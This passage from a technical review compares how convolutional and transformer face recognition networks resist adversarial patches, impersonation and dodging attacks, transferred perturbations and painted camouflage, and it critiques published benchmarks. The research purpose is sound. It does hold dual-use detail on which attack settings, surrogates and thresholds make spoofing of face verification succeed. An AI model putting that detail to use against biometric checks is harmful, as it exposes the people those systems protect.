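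The four networks also may not have had comparable training. Dutta and Zhang say they followed the retraining procedure of Li and Ji, who designed it for a single convolutional network already trained on the full VGGFace collection. Li and Ji replaced that network's last layer with one for ten people, trained it for 30 epochs (passes through the training photographs) and reached 98.94 per cent accuracy. Dutta and Zhang do not state whether their own networks started from weights trained on faces or on ImageNet, or how accurate they were before the attack. If VGG16 had already been trained on millions of faces and the Swin networks on none, the comparison on faces would partly measure that difference in training.

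Pre-training can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. Cools, Maathuis and van Oers (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, tested adversarial patches on four ViTs with the same basic design but different pre-training. The ViTs had to detect whether an image contained a person, which is a simpler task than face recognition. The patches' success rate ranged from 40 to almost 100 per cent, a much wider gap than any between the convolutional and transformer networks in the IAP study.

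The comparison does not include a plain ViT. Among common transformers, Swin is one of the most similar to convolutional networks. A plain ViT uses global attention, so the influence of an adversarial patch in one corner might spread through it quite differently. The results for Swin do not show whether this would help the attacker or the defender.

The study's remaining experiments add little to the comparison between convolutional and transformer networks. IAP still succeeded 78.6 to 100 per cent of the time against six defences designed to find and neutralise patches, but the researchers tested these only with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also generated patches on each of the four networks and applied them to six others, but this attack was untargeted and all six were convolutional. A version for attackers who can only submit queries was also untargeted, and it succeeded on 89 to 97 per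 cent of ImageNet images across five convolutional networks. An untargeted trial with printed patches on five kinds of object succeeded 70 per cent of the time.

Finally, the face experiment classifies images into ten identities, without comparing embeddings against a decision threshold. A patch could easily make a network choose the wrong identity but still fail to bring the image's embedding close to that of a particular face. The success rate of 98 or 99 per cent therefore can't be used to estimate how often the same patches would pass a face verification check.

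## Impersonation attacks on convolutional face recognition networks

In Dutta and Zhang's comparison of two convolutional networks, one attack's success rate was 20 percentage points higher on VGG16 than on ResNet-50. A gap between convolutional and transformer networks is weak evidence that architecture matters unless it is larger than gaps like this one, and two networks are too few to estimate how large such gaps usually are. Studies of face verification, which the patch experiment left out, have attacked many more convolutional networks.

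RobFR, Yang and colleagues' benchmark of fifteen convolutional networks, is the usual starting point. Newer attacks transfer much better than those in RobFR, but its minimum perturbations are still useful because the benchmark tested every network with the same attacks on the same pairs of photographs.

### Backbone against training loss

The choice of networks allows two comparisons. Eight of the fifteen have different backbones but the same training loss, and five have the same backbone, a ResNet-50 adapted to faces and called IResNet50, but were trained with different losses. Most of these losses train the network as a classifier, as ArcFace does, and make the correct person's score harder to raise. With θ for the angle between an image's embedding and that person's weight vector, and m for a fixed margin, they replace the score cos θ as follows:

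- A-Softmax (used in SphereFace): cos(mθ)
- LMCL (used in CosFace) and AM-Softmax: cos θ − m
- ArcFace: cos(θ + m)

The table gives the median minimum perturbation under the basic iterative method, measured by the normalised ℓ2 norm in pixel levels (0 to 255). A higher number means a more resistant network.

| Network | Backbone | Loss | Parameters (millions) | Threshold (squared distance) | Impersonation | Dodging |
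|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | InceptionResNet | Triplet | 27.9 | 1.159 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| SphereFace | Sphere20 | A-Softmax | 28.1 | 1.301 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| CosFace | Sphere20 | LMCL | 22.7 | 1.507 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| ArcFace | IR-SE50 | ArcFace | 43.8 | 1.432 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| MobileFace | MobileFaceNet | LMCL | 1.2 | 1.578 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| MobileNet | MobileNet | LMCL | 3.8 | 1.683 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
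| MobileNetV2 | MobileNetV2 | LMCL | 2.9 | 1.547 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | ShuffleNetV1 | LMCL | 1.5 | 1.619 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | LMCL | 1.8 | 1.552 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | LMCL | 40.3 | 1.618 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Softmax-IR | IResNet50 | Softmax | 43.6 | 1.315 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| SphereFace-IR | IResNet50 | A-Softmax | 43.6 | 1.277 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| AM-IR | IResNet50 | AM-Softmax | 43.6 | 1.083 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
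| CosFace-IR | IResNet50 | LMCL | 43.6 | 1.552 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| ArcFace-IR | IResNet50 | ArcFace | 43.6 | 1.445 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, robustness to white-box impersonation attacks varies more with the training loss than with the architecture. The minimum perturbation ranges from 0.41 to 0.58 across backbones trained with LMCL, and from 0.50 to 0.73 across losses on IResNet50. The range is also wider across losses under the ℓ∞ norm (0.92 to 1.41, against 0.77 to 1.09 across backbones) and with the stronger Carlini and Wagner attack (0.49 to 0.71, against 0.39 to 0.55). These results contradict the benchmark's best-known conclusion, that architecture matters more for robustness than the training loss. The dodging results do support that conclusion, with a minimum perturbation of 0.62 to 0.91 across the same backbones and 0.77 to 0.91 across the same losses.

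These results are not enough to conclude that the loss matters more than the backbone. AM-Softmax and LMCL are the same formula under two names, yet AM-IR needs a perturbation of 0.50 and CosFace-IR needs 0.56. For dodging, the two models differ by 0.14, the full range across losses. Something else in their training must explain these differences, perhaps the size of the margin or chance. Without AM-IR, the spread across losses for impersonation falls to 0.17, the same as the spread across backbones.

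Differences in threshold also make the networks harder to compare. The LMCL networks have similar thresholds, between 1.507 and 1.683, while the IResNet50 networks range from 1.083 to 1.552. Changing the loss therefore changes both how close an impersonator must get to the target and how the network responds to pixels. Across all fifteen networks, impersonation tends to need a smaller perturbation when the threshold is higher. The correlation is about −0.5, or −0.7 without AM-IR, which is easy to impersonate on despite having the strictest threshold. If thresholds alone explained the order, a higher threshold should also make dodging harder, but the correlation for dodging is close to zero.

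Network size is a more consistent factor. Among the networks trained with LMCL, impersonation requires 0.41 to 0.50 for the five with fewer than 4 million parameters and 0.56 to 0.58 for the three with more than 20 million. A comparison of a small convolutional network with a large transformer could therefore show a difference in robustness that is due to size rather than attention.

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered images, makes a much larger difference than the choice of ordinary network. Yang and colleagues trained six networks this way, with different losses or training methods, and the minimum ℓ2 perturbation for impersonation rose to between 2.34 and 2.73, at least three times the highest impersonation value in the table. Their accuracy on LFW was between 85.0 and 91.3 per cent, compared with above 98 per cent for all the ordinary networks.

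### Why impersonation can need less than dodging

Impersonation needs a smaller perturbation than dodging on fourteen of the fifteen networks Yang and colleagues tested, all except FaceNet. Yet they describe impersonation as the harder goal, as does the survey by Vakhshiteh and colleagues.

The starting distances probably explain this. Embeddings of different people tend to be roughly at right angles, so the squared distance between them is near 2. On ShuffleNetV1, whose threshold is 1.619, an impersonator has to reduce this distance by about 0.4. A dodger starts with two photographs of the same person, whose embeddings are much closer together, and has to increase the distance to 1.619. On FaceNet, whose threshold is 1.159, the impersonator has to change the distance more and the dodger less.

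In face verification, unlike in classification, impersonation and dodging both require moving a similarity score across the same threshold, in opposite directions. Depending on where the threshold is set, either can be easier in a white-box attack, where the attacker can follow the gradient directly towards the target. When the perturbation has to transfer to another network, impersonation usually becomes harder than dodging.

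### Visibility of white-box and transferred attacks

All the minimum perturbations in the table are below one pixel level in 255. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so a perturbation of 0.41 would mean changing about one value in six by a single level. Even under the ℓ∞ norm, the median for impersonation is at most 1.41 levels. Nobody would see such a change on any of the fifteen networks, so visibility is not a useful way to compare networks for white-box attacks on this kind of system.

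Impersonation attacks on a classifier that covers many people can require visible noise. In *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, Li, Khalil and colleagues made white-box attacks on VGG-Face, a convolutional network that chooses among 2,622 celebrities. They measured the noise in the same unit as the normalised ℓ2 norm. After looking at one face with increasing amounts of noise, they judged the altered pixels easy to see above 2 levels. Attacks impersonated a randomly chosen target 10.4 per cent of the time within a limit of 1.5 levels, and 39.9 per cent within a limit of 2. The median attack therefore needed more than 2 levels, whereas the highest median for impersonation in the table is 0.73.

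Several differences could explain this. The altered face had to score higher as the target than as anyone else on the list, including the attacker, whom the network had learned to recognise. The attack also rounded its changes to whole levels at each step. Because the study covers only one victim network, it cannot show how much the architecture contributed.

The noise needed for an impersonation attack depends on who impersonates whom. A photograph of Michael Crichton needed a noise level of 0.88 to pass as A. J. Buckley, but 2.26 to pass as Boris Kodjoe. These levels differ by a factor of 2.6 on a single network, whereas the most and least resistant networks in RobFR differ by a factor of 1.8. When Li and colleagues restricted both attackers and targets to young white men, the success rate within a limit of 1.5 rose from 10.4 to 25.7 per cent. Two studies that choose their pairs of people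 differently may therefore report different robustness for the same network.

Transfer needs much larger changes. The benchmark's transfer tests allowed every pixel value to change by up to 8 levels, and later attacks often set no pixel limit. *Adv-Attribute* (Jia, Yin and colleagues, 2022) used an image generator to alter attributes such as a smile, a moustache or pale skin until the face resembled the target to the surrogate networks. The altered images had a mean squared error of about 70, which on the usual pixel scale is a typical change of more than 8 levels.

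They also report the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the statistics of their features in a trained network. A lower value means the sets look more alike. Their attack scored 74.9 on photographs from the FFHQ collection, against 113.6 for an ordinary iterative attack with a similar mean squared error. Its edits were thus about as large, but the edited images looked more like real photographs. Each score is an average across victim networks, so the scores cannot show whether fooling one network requires a more visible change than fooling another.

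### Transfer when the backbone or the loss changes

In the benchmark's transfer tests, each of the fifteen networks served as the surrogate for attacks on the other fourteen. Perturbations transferred best between backbones of the same family, and they also transferred well between networks trained with an additive margin (CosFace, AM-Softmax and ArcFace). Perturbations computed on FaceNet seldom worked on other networks. Light networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet were the easiest to fool.

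The benchmark presents these results as colour charts. Li and Shao (2025) give numerical results in *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples*. They tested twelve networks with the same names as those in the benchmark on 3,000 pairs from LFW. They divided the networks into three groups of four and used each network as a surrogate for the other three in its group. The table averages the twelve transfers in each group for the ordinary momentum attack, with a budget of 8 levels.

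| Difference between surrogate and victim | Impersonation (%) | Lowest and highest (%) | Dodging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss only (all IResNet50) | 80.8 | 56.5 to 99.9 | 96.1 |
| Backbone only (all LMCL) | 76.6 | 48.0 to 96.3 | 83.2 |
| Four public networks, mostly differing in both | 48.3 | 23.9 to 81.0 | 70.2 |

Changing the backbone reduces transfer much more than changing the loss does in dodging attacks. In impersonation attacks, the two differ by only 4 points, while results within each group vary by at least 40 points. As with minimum perturbations, the evidence that architecture matters more comes mainly from dodging, the untargeted attack.

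Transfer falls sharply among the four public networks, FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace. The drop cannot be attributed to architecture alone, because the networks come from different research teams and may differ in training data and image preparation as well as in backbone and loss. The two highest transfer rates in this group, 74 and 81 per cent, are between SphereFace and CosFace, which have the same backbone in RobFR.

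The similarity between the CosFace and ArcFace losses is even clearer when the networks share a backbone. Impersonation attacks transfer between CosFace-IR and ArcFace-IR more than 99 per cent of the time in both directions. They transfer from CosFace-IR to SphereFace-IR, which has the same backbone, 56.5 per cent of the time. Networks with identical architectures can therefore differ a good deal in which perturbations fool them.

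FaceNet's isolation is partly real. When ArcFace is the victim, perturbations from FaceNet achieve impersonation 23.9 per cent of the time, against 47.5 per cent for those from SphereFace and 49.7 per cent for those from CosFace. The threshold cannot explain this difference, because it is the same in all three cases. FaceNet's resistance as a victim is less certain. Perturbations from the other three networks achieve impersonation on it about 29 per cent of the time, the lowest average in the group, but they achieve dodging 62 per cent of the time, slightly more than the average on ArcFace. A strict threshold would produce this pattern, since it makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. Li and Shao do not state their thresholds, but FaceNet has the strictest of the four in RobFR.

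The claim about light networks also needs qualifying. Among the networks trained with LMCL, impersonation attacks transfer to MobileFace and ShuffleNetV1 about 85 per cent of the time on average. They transfer to MobileNetV2 68 per cent of the time, barely more than the 67 per cent for ResNet-50, which has about fourteen times as many parameters.

At the other extreme, Li, Khalil and colleagues took 10,000 images that had fooled VGG-Face and tested them on AlexNet, an older convolutional network that they had retrained on the same people. AlexNet misidentified most of them, but never as the intended target. Part of the reason must be that their attack stopped as soon as VGG-Face classified an image as the target, so even VGG-Face only barely made that match. The momentum attack instead runs for a fixed number of steps.

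### Attacks that spread the perturbation over the face

Yang and colleagues suspected that attacks transfer poorly between face recognition networks because each network relies on different parts of the face. Their Grad-CAM maps of several networks highlighted different regions of the same photograph. An iterative attack concentrates on the regions that its surrogate uses, and the victim network may rely little on those regions.

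Their remedy, landmark-guided cutout, hides parts of the face from the surrogate during the attack. At each step it blanks out four 7-by-7-pixel squares centred on randomly chosen landmarks, such as points around the eyes and nose. The squares cover less than 2 per cent of the face crop, but they hide areas the surrogate would otherwise rely on most, so the attack has to use other features as well. The blanking affects only the gradient computation, so the finished image has no missing squares.

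Yang and colleagues found that this improved transfer over the older attacks. In Li and Shao's tests, average impersonation success across the four public networks rose only slightly, from 48.3 to 49.6 per cent. Li and Shao argue that a face with parts removed does not reliably show which regions another network would rely on.

Their own method, the attention-aggregated attack, keeps the face whole. It first runs an ordinary attack and, at each step, records which internal features of the surrogate most affect the similarity to the target. As the perturbation grows, the surrogate comes to rely on different parts of the face. The method adds up these records and computes a new perturbation that acts on the combined features, including those the surrogate did not use at first. Average impersonation success on the same four networks rose to 53.0 per cent, and to 57.7 per cent when the attack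 also randomly resized the image at each step.

The budget had a larger effect. With MobileFace as the surrogate and the ordinary momentum attack, impersonation succeeded 82.3 per cent of the time on ResNet-50 at a budget of 8 levels, but only 42.6 per cent at 4. On MobileNetV2, the success rate fell from 78.5 to 38.0 per cent. Using three different surrogates instead of one raised the MobileNetV2 rate at a budget of 4 to 57.1 per cent. Comparisons of transfer rates across studies have to account for both the budget and the number of surrogates.

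### Knowledge of the architecture or of the training data

If perturbations transfer best between similar networks, knowing the victim's architecture should help an attacker. In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues measured how much it helps and compared this with the benefit of knowing the training data. They attacked five convolutional networks: VGGFace, FaceNet and three versions of ArcFace with 18, 50 and 101 layers. Each was a closed-set classifier of 100 people, and the attacks aimed at dodging.

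An attacker who did not know the architecture used a combination of the other four networks as the surrogate, and one who did not know the training data trained the surrogate on other photographs of the same 100 people. The four attacks were a faint perturbation of the whole image and strong patterns on an eyeglass frame, on stickers or on a face mask. Averaged over all networks and attacks, the success rate was 29 per cent when the attacker knew neither the architecture nor the training data, 33 per cent when the attacker knew only the training data and 63 per cent when the attacker knew only the architecture. The difference was largest for sticker attacks on FaceNet, which succeeded 1 per cent of the time with the training data and 92 per cent with the architecture.

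The whole-image attack on ArcFace50 showed the opposite pattern, succeeding 90 per cent of the time when the attacker knew the training data and 81 per cent when the attacker knew the architecture. The attacker who did not know the architecture still had similar networks, ArcFace18 and ArcFace101, among the surrogates. Knowing the exact architecture may add little when similar ones are available.

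The experiment may also exaggerate the importance of architecture. Tong and colleagues built each victim by adding a final layer to a publicly available face network and training it on the 100 people. If they prepared the surrogates in the same way, a surrogate with the victim's architecture also began with the victim's pre-trained weights. The attacker would then have known most of what the victim had learned, as well as its design. To isolate the effect of architecture, both networks would have to start from different random weights. Because the goal was dodging, the result also does not show that an impersonator would gain as much. In Li and Shao's figures, a shared backbone helped dodging far more than it helped impersonation.

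### Recent attacks and their victims

Success rates for transferred impersonation attacks have risen steeply since 2022, mainly on four convolutional networks that many studies attack: IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace. IR152 is a residual network with 152 layers. IRSE50 has 50 layers and an added step that reweights its feature channels.

In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues used MobileFace as the surrogate, photographs from LFW and a perturbation budget of 10 levels. Their method, diverse parameters augmentation, trains more copies of the surrogate, some from its existing weights and some from random ones. It saves copies at several points during training and attacks them all together. It also adjusts the copies' internal features to make them harder to fool, so the attack has to find a stronger perturbation.

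Convolutional victims can differ greatly in how often the same attack succeeds. A plain attack on the original surrogate, MobileFace, succeeded 73.4 per cent of the time on IRSE50, 7.5 per cent on FaceNet and 5.3 per cent on IR152. IRSE50 and IR152 differ by 68 points even though both are residual networks. Attacking the additional copies raised the rates on IRSE50, FaceNet and IR152 to 91.3, 67.9 and 35.9 per cent, and the full method raised them to 98.2, 90.8 and 67.7 per cent. These increases show that most of the apparent immunity of FaceNet and IR152 came from the weakness of the plain attack.

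Zhou and colleagues attacked six more networks with FaceNet as the surrogate, and succeeded between 77.1 and 89.3 per cent of the time. They identify these six by training loss, not backbone, so the results cannot be used to compare architectures.

*Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) does not use a pixel budget. For each pair of people, it adjusts a small part of the image generator Stable Diffusion until the face it produces resembles the target to three surrogate networks. It then blends this face into the original photograph and tests the result on the fourth network. The table compares its results with those of the two other methods that used the same victim networks. Adv-Attribute used two surrogates and did not test IRSE50.

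| Method | Photographs | False accept rate | IR152 (%) | IRSE50 (%) | FaceNet (%) | MobileFace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Attribute | FFHQ | 1 per cent | 46.3 | not tested | 31.9 | 49.9 |
| Diverse parameters augmentation | LFW | 0.1 per cent | 67.7 | 98.2 | 90.8 | surrogate |
| Adv-TGD | FFHQ | 1 per cent | 88.8 | 94.6 | 63.4 | 95.4 |

FaceNet is the hardest victim for both generator-based methods, but diverse parameters augmentation succeeds against it more often than against IR152, by 23 points. Differences in the studies' surrogates, photographs and thresholds could have changed the order. Still, whether FaceNet is the most resistant of the common victims, as it is reputed to be, depends on how the attack works. FaceNet and IR152 are both convolutional and have both proved harder to attack than IRSE50, so the same result for a transformer under a single attack would not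 by itself show that transformers are more resistant.

Ahmadieh and Karimian describe their method as working across architectures, but the transformer in their study, FLUX.1, is an image generator that produces the altered faces, not a network under attack. It replaces Stable Diffusion in one experiment. None of the named backbones attacked in these studies is a transformer, so the rates above don't directly measure how vulnerable transformer face networks are. A separate, smaller set of studies has attacked those networks.

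Ahmadieh and Karimian also report that Adv-TGD moves the jawline, eye shape and skin texture towards the target's. To that extent, the network is accepting a face that has become more like the target's, which any accurate network might do, so it is unclear whether this should count as an adversarial attack. Their average SSIM of 0.981 does not measure resemblance to the target, because it compares the result with the attacker's original photograph, and it includes the unchanged background. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.2 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 10 levels per value. People notice noise at 2 levels, but a smooth change in the shape of a face can be much larger and still look natural. These scores are also averages for the method, not for each victim.

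### Thresholds and false accept rates

The attacks in the last table were tested against systems of different strictness. Adv-Attribute and Adv-TGD set each victim's threshold at a false accept rate of 0.01, so one stranger in a hundred would pass without any attack. Zhou and colleagues used 0.001, or one in a thousand, and the airport study described earlier used one in ten thousand. A stricter threshold can only lower the success rate of a given set of altered images, so the two generator-based methods had the easier task. Readers can't convert these methods' rates to the stricter settings because the published figures show only how many images crossed the threshold, not by how much.

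Yang and colleagues chose each threshold for the best accuracy on LFW, which leaves the false accept rate open. LFW has equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, so even if every error were a false accept,

FAR ≤ 2 · (1 − accuracy)

The rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.6 per cent for ResNet-50, which has an accuracy of 99.7 per cent, and as high as 3.6 per cent for SphereFace, which has an accuracy of 98.2 per cent. Some of the differences between networks in the benchmark may therefore arise because the networks are not equally strict.

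Setting every network's threshold to give the same false accept rate removes this problem only on photographs like those used to set the thresholds. The networks attacked in Adv-TGD should have accepted about 1 per cent of strangers, but on unaltered photographs from the CelebA-HQ collection, FaceNet accepted 0.8 per cent, IRSE50 5.6 per cent and MobileFace 13.6 per cent. The attack's 96.2 per cent success rate against MobileFace on that collection therefore includes many pairs that the network would have accepted with little or no alteration. This hardly affects the ranking of the networks under an attack as strong as Adv-TGD, but it could decide the ranking under a weak one.

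*Adv-Attribute* seems to include such a case in its tests of adversarially trained networks. Jia and colleagues kept the original threshold for one of these networks, and on FFHQ the fast gradient sign method, a weak single-step attack, succeeded against it about 20 per cent of the time. The rate varied by only 0.2 points across three pairs of surrogates. Against the ordinary networks, the same attack succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time. Because the choice of surrogates made almost no difference, the perturbation probably contributed little, and most of the face pairs counted as successes would have passed unaltered. Taken at face value, the figures would mean that adversarial training had made the network easier to fool.

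Networks set to the same false accept rate can have different similarity thresholds. At a rate of 1 per cent, an image had to reach a cosine similarity of 0.167 on IR152, 0.302 on MobileFace and 0.409 on FaceNet. FaceNet had the highest threshold and was the hardest to attack. But Adv-Attribute succeeded slightly less often on IR152 than on MobileFace, even though IR152's threshold was much lower. The threshold therefore explains only part of the difference in attack success between the networks.

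The direction of the effect also depends on the attacker's goal. Tong and colleagues tested dodging on verification systems with a false accept rate of 0.1 per cent, assuming the attacker knew neither the architecture nor the training data. Stickers succeeded 56 per cent of the time on VGGFace, compared with 5 per cent when VGGFace served as a closed-set classifier. They concluded that open-set systems are more vulnerable. But a strict threshold makes dodging easier, because the system rejects a face after a smaller loss of similarity, and it would make impersonation harder. Even for dodging, the whole-image attack succeeded less often on the verification system than on the closed-set classifier, at 26 per cent compared with 40 per cent.

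### Preprocessing

RobFR starts with the same aligned crop of 112 by 112 pixels for every network, then resizes it and rescales its pixel values to fit each network's input. Resizing averages neighbouring pixels, which can weaken a fine perturbation before it reaches the first layer. Two networks with different input sizes may therefore receive different versions of the same altered image.

Yang and colleagues tested such steps as defences. Without any defence, the minimum ℓ2 perturbation for impersonation under the basic iterative method was at most 0.73 on the fifteen networks. JPEG compression before the network raised it to 1.16, and random resizing and padding raised it to 2.20. Accuracy remained above 99 per cent. Either step made a bigger difference than replacing the most vulnerable of the fifteen backbones and losses with the most resistant. Reducing the number of brightness levels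 left the minimum at 0.73.

A better attack removes some of this protection. Against JPEG compression, the Carlini and Wagner method needed only 0.67, which is within the range for undefended networks. The compression had mostly disrupted the simpler attack's search for a perturbation. Random resizing held up better, with a minimum of 2.02. It changes the image differently each time the system processes it, so the same perturbation has to work for many versions.

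Li, Khalil and colleagues applied three standard noise filters to 100 altered images, and VGG-Face still classified every image as the target. This is surprising because their attack stops at the first success, which leaves little margin. They do not report how strong the filters were, but the result at least shows that smoothing an image does not always remove a perturbation.

A comparison of architectures should therefore prepare images in the same way for every network, from the crop to the final resizing. Otherwise, a network that receives a small or heavily smoothed image may seem robust only because preprocessing altered the perturbation. This is a particular risk with transformers, which often use a different input size from the convolutional networks they are compared with.

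## Attacks on face recognition networks with transformer backbones

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested face-paint patterns designed for dodging, not impersonation, on seven convolutional networks and three that they class as transformers. They tested the patterns as digital overlays, as images from a generative model and as real paint. They conclude that transformers are significantly more robust than convolutional networks, but only the results from the generated images clearly support this.

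Few published studies test impersonation on a transformer trained for face verification. These studies generate a new face instead of altering a photograph, so they do not show how visible an alteration must be.

### Stripes and chevrons on ten networks

Each pattern in *Adversarial Camouflage* consists of stripes or chevrons described by a few numbers that set their colours, angle and width. A stripe must be at least one-sixteenth as wide as the image, so that a person could paint it. The optimisation starts from a random pattern and blends it over selected regions of the face at 40 per cent opacity. It then uses the network's gradient to adjust these numbers so that the painted face's embedding moves away from a reference embedding. This produces one pattern for all faces, which is a much weaker attack than a perturbation computed for a single photograph.

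Borsukiewicz and colleagues optimised patterns on four of the ten networks: a FaceNet, two IResNet50 networks trained on different data, and TransFace, a vision transformer for faces. They ran the optimisation ten times on each network, starting from random patterns. The patterns could have any colour in one setting but had to stay close to a fixed list of colours in the other.

The table shows the percentage of the time each network still recognised people correctly, so a lower number means a more successful attack. The same chevron pattern appears in both columns. It was optimised on TransFace and could have any colour. The stripes were optimised on IResNet50 with restricted colours.

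| Network | Training data | Generated images, chevrons | Painted people, chevrons | Painted people, stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IResNet18 | Glint360K | 16.8 | 97.2 | 96.7 |
| IResNet50 | Glint360K | 31.0 | 80.1 | 82.9 |
| IResNet100 | Glint360K | 11.7 | 95.0 | 95.5 |
| FaceNet | CASIA-WebFace | 3.5 | 55.3 | 62.1 |
| FaceNet | VGGFace2 | 16.2 | 48.7 | 62.3 |
| IResNet50 | IDiff-Face (synthetic) | 36.5 | 78.7 | 77.6 |
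| IResNet50 | SFace (synthetic) | 4.1 | 68.0 | 67.7 |
| SwinFace | MS-Celeb-1M | 48.7 | 94.1 | 96.8 |
| TransFace | Glint360K | 49.7 | 90.7 | 91.2 |
| EdgeFace | WebFace260M | 44.2 | 94.4 | 94.9 |

Borsukiewicz and colleagues count the networks in the last three rows as transformers. EdgeFace, however, is a hybrid, because it is based on EdgeNeXt, which combines convolutional layers with attention. SwinFace is a Swin transformer trained to estimate age and expression as well as identity. Of the three, only TransFace has neither a convolutional nor a window-based design.

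### Digital overlays

The overlay tests compare TransFace with an IResNet50, both trained on the Glint360K photographs. The table gives each network's recognition accuracy, in per cent, under the best pattern from each optimisation, regardless of colour.

| Pattern optimised on | Chevrons: IResNet50 | Chevrons: TransFace | Stripes: IResNet50 | Stripes: TransFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (CASIA-WebFace) | 57.9 | 36.4 | 70.8 | 73.6 |
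| IResNet50 (IDiff-Face) | 82.8 | 85.3 | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| IResNet50 (Glint360K) | 64.4 | 78.5 | 83.3 | 95.8 |
| TransFace | 53.0 | 46.6 | 79.7 | 48.8 |

TransFace was easier to fool than IResNet50 in the white-box case. Patterns optimised on TransFace reduced its accuracy to 46.6 and 48.8 per cent, while those optimised on IResNet50 left that network's accuracy at 64.4 and 83.3 per cent.

Part of this gap comes from a poor search on IResNet50, since patterns found on FaceNet and TransFace harmed it more than its own did. A fairer comparison uses the most harmful of the four patterns for each victim, whichever network it was found on. TransFace still does worse, at 36.4 per cent for chevrons and 48.8 per cent for stripes, against 53.0 and 70.8 per cent for IResNet50.

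With restricted colours, the white-box result for chevrons reverses, with TransFace at 95.7 per cent and IResNet50 at 84.5. For stripes, the two are about level, at 89.7 and 88.6. TransFace was more accurate on eight of the sixteen patterns and IResNet50 on the other eight. The overlay results are therefore no evidence that the transformer is more robust than a convolutional network with the same training data.

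### Images from a generative model

A flat overlay ignores the shape of the face. To get more realistic images, Borsukiewicz and colleagues used GPT-5.2, through ChatGPT, to draw eight patterns (six optimised and two random) onto 92 photographs of 32 people. Regeneration alone did not destroy the identity, since every network still recognised at least 98 per cent of the photographs correctly when GPT-5.2 regenerated them without a pattern.

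These images are the main evidence for the study's conclusion. SwinFace, TransFace and EdgeFace were more accurate than all seven convolutional networks under all six optimised patterns. Under the strongest pattern, the chevrons in the first table, they scored 44 to 50 per cent, while the three IResNets trained on Glint360K scored 12 to 31 per cent. If the ten networks were ranked at random, these three would have a 1 in 120 chance of taking the top three places. TransFace kept its lead even on chevrons optimised against it.

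The generated images do not reproduce the effect of real paint, however. One random pattern reduced IResNet100 to 76.2 per cent on generated images, but only to 98.4 per cent when volunteers wore it. The generator also changed the angle, colour and width of the stripes somewhat. Borsukiewicz and colleagues regard this as a useful imitation of careless painting, but the test therefore measures resistance to these changes as well as to the pattern. The transformers may simply cope better with the changes.

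### Twenty painted volunteers

For the physical test, three painters used water-based paint and paint sticks to apply a random pattern, the strong chevrons and the restricted stripes to 20 volunteers. The researchers took 1,120 photographs, some without paint, in five poses and at two distances. Average accuracy fell from 99.5 per cent without paint to 94.9 with the random pattern, 82.8 with the stripes and 80.2 with the chevrons.

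The transformers' advantage largely disappeared. Under the chevrons, they scored 91 to 94 per cent, and the IResNets trained on Glint360K scored 80 to 97 per cent. IResNet100 and IResNet18, the smallest of these IResNets, were both more accurate than all three transformers. Under the stripes, SwinFace scored 0.1 percentage points higher than IResNet18.

The transformers still look much better than the seven convolutional networks as a group, averaging 93 per cent under the chevrons against 75. Most of that difference comes from the two FaceNets and the two networks trained on synthetic faces, which together averaged 63 per cent. The three IResNets trained on Glint360K averaged 91, only 2 points below the transformers.

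Borsukiewicz and colleagues say that their simulations generally preserve the order of patterns and models. The chevrons were the strongest pattern in both tests, but the order of the models held only loosely. Under the chevrons, the rank correlation between the generated and painted results is about 0.4 across the ten networks, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. IResNet100 rose from eighth place to second, and IResNet18 from sixth to first.

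Small differences in the painted results mean little. With only 20 volunteers, one unusual face could produce a difference of 2 or 3 points. The results also depend on each network's threshold, which the researchers set using the unpainted photographs. Most of the networks separated same-person and different-person pairs almost perfectly in those photographs. When there is a wide gap between the two groups' similarity scores, any threshold in the gap gives the same accuracy on unpainted faces, but a higher one rejects more painted faces.

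Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that a stricter threshold may also explain why several volunteers could not unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing the paint. The paint moved similarity scores towards the threshold even when they did not cross it, so the accuracy figures understate the pattern's effect on the embeddings.

### Training data and backbone

The seven convolutional networks and three transformers differ in training data as well as architecture. All three transformers were trained on large collections of real faces. Of the convolutional networks, only the three IResNets trained on Glint360K had comparable data. The FaceNets were trained on CASIA-WebFace and VGGFace2, which are older and smaller.

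Three of the networks share the IResNet50 backbone, so comparing them helps to show how much training data can matter. With the painted chevrons, this backbone scored 80.1 per cent after training on Glint360K, 78.7 after training on IDiff-Face and 68.0 after training on SFace. On generated images, the scores varied much more, from 4.1 to 36.5 per cent. The best of the three was trained on synthetic faces, but none matched the transformers' scores on these images.

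The closest comparison of architectures is between TransFace and the three IResNets trained on Glint360K. TransFace was the most accurate of the four on generated images under the strong chevrons, by 19 points. On painted faces it came third under both patterns, ahead of IResNet50. The poor result for IResNet50 is hard to explain, because the shallower IResNet18 and the deeper IResNet100 were both at least 12 points more accurate under either pattern. Because accuracy varied this much within one convolutional family, a single transformer trained on the same data is not enough to establish how transformers in general would behave. The training also differed despite the shared dataset, because TransFace changed the training procedure along with the backbone.

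### Impersonation by face reconstruction

An attack on a stored embedding uses the target's embedding to generate a face that a network will accept as that person. The attacker has no original photograph to preserve and no perturbation budget.

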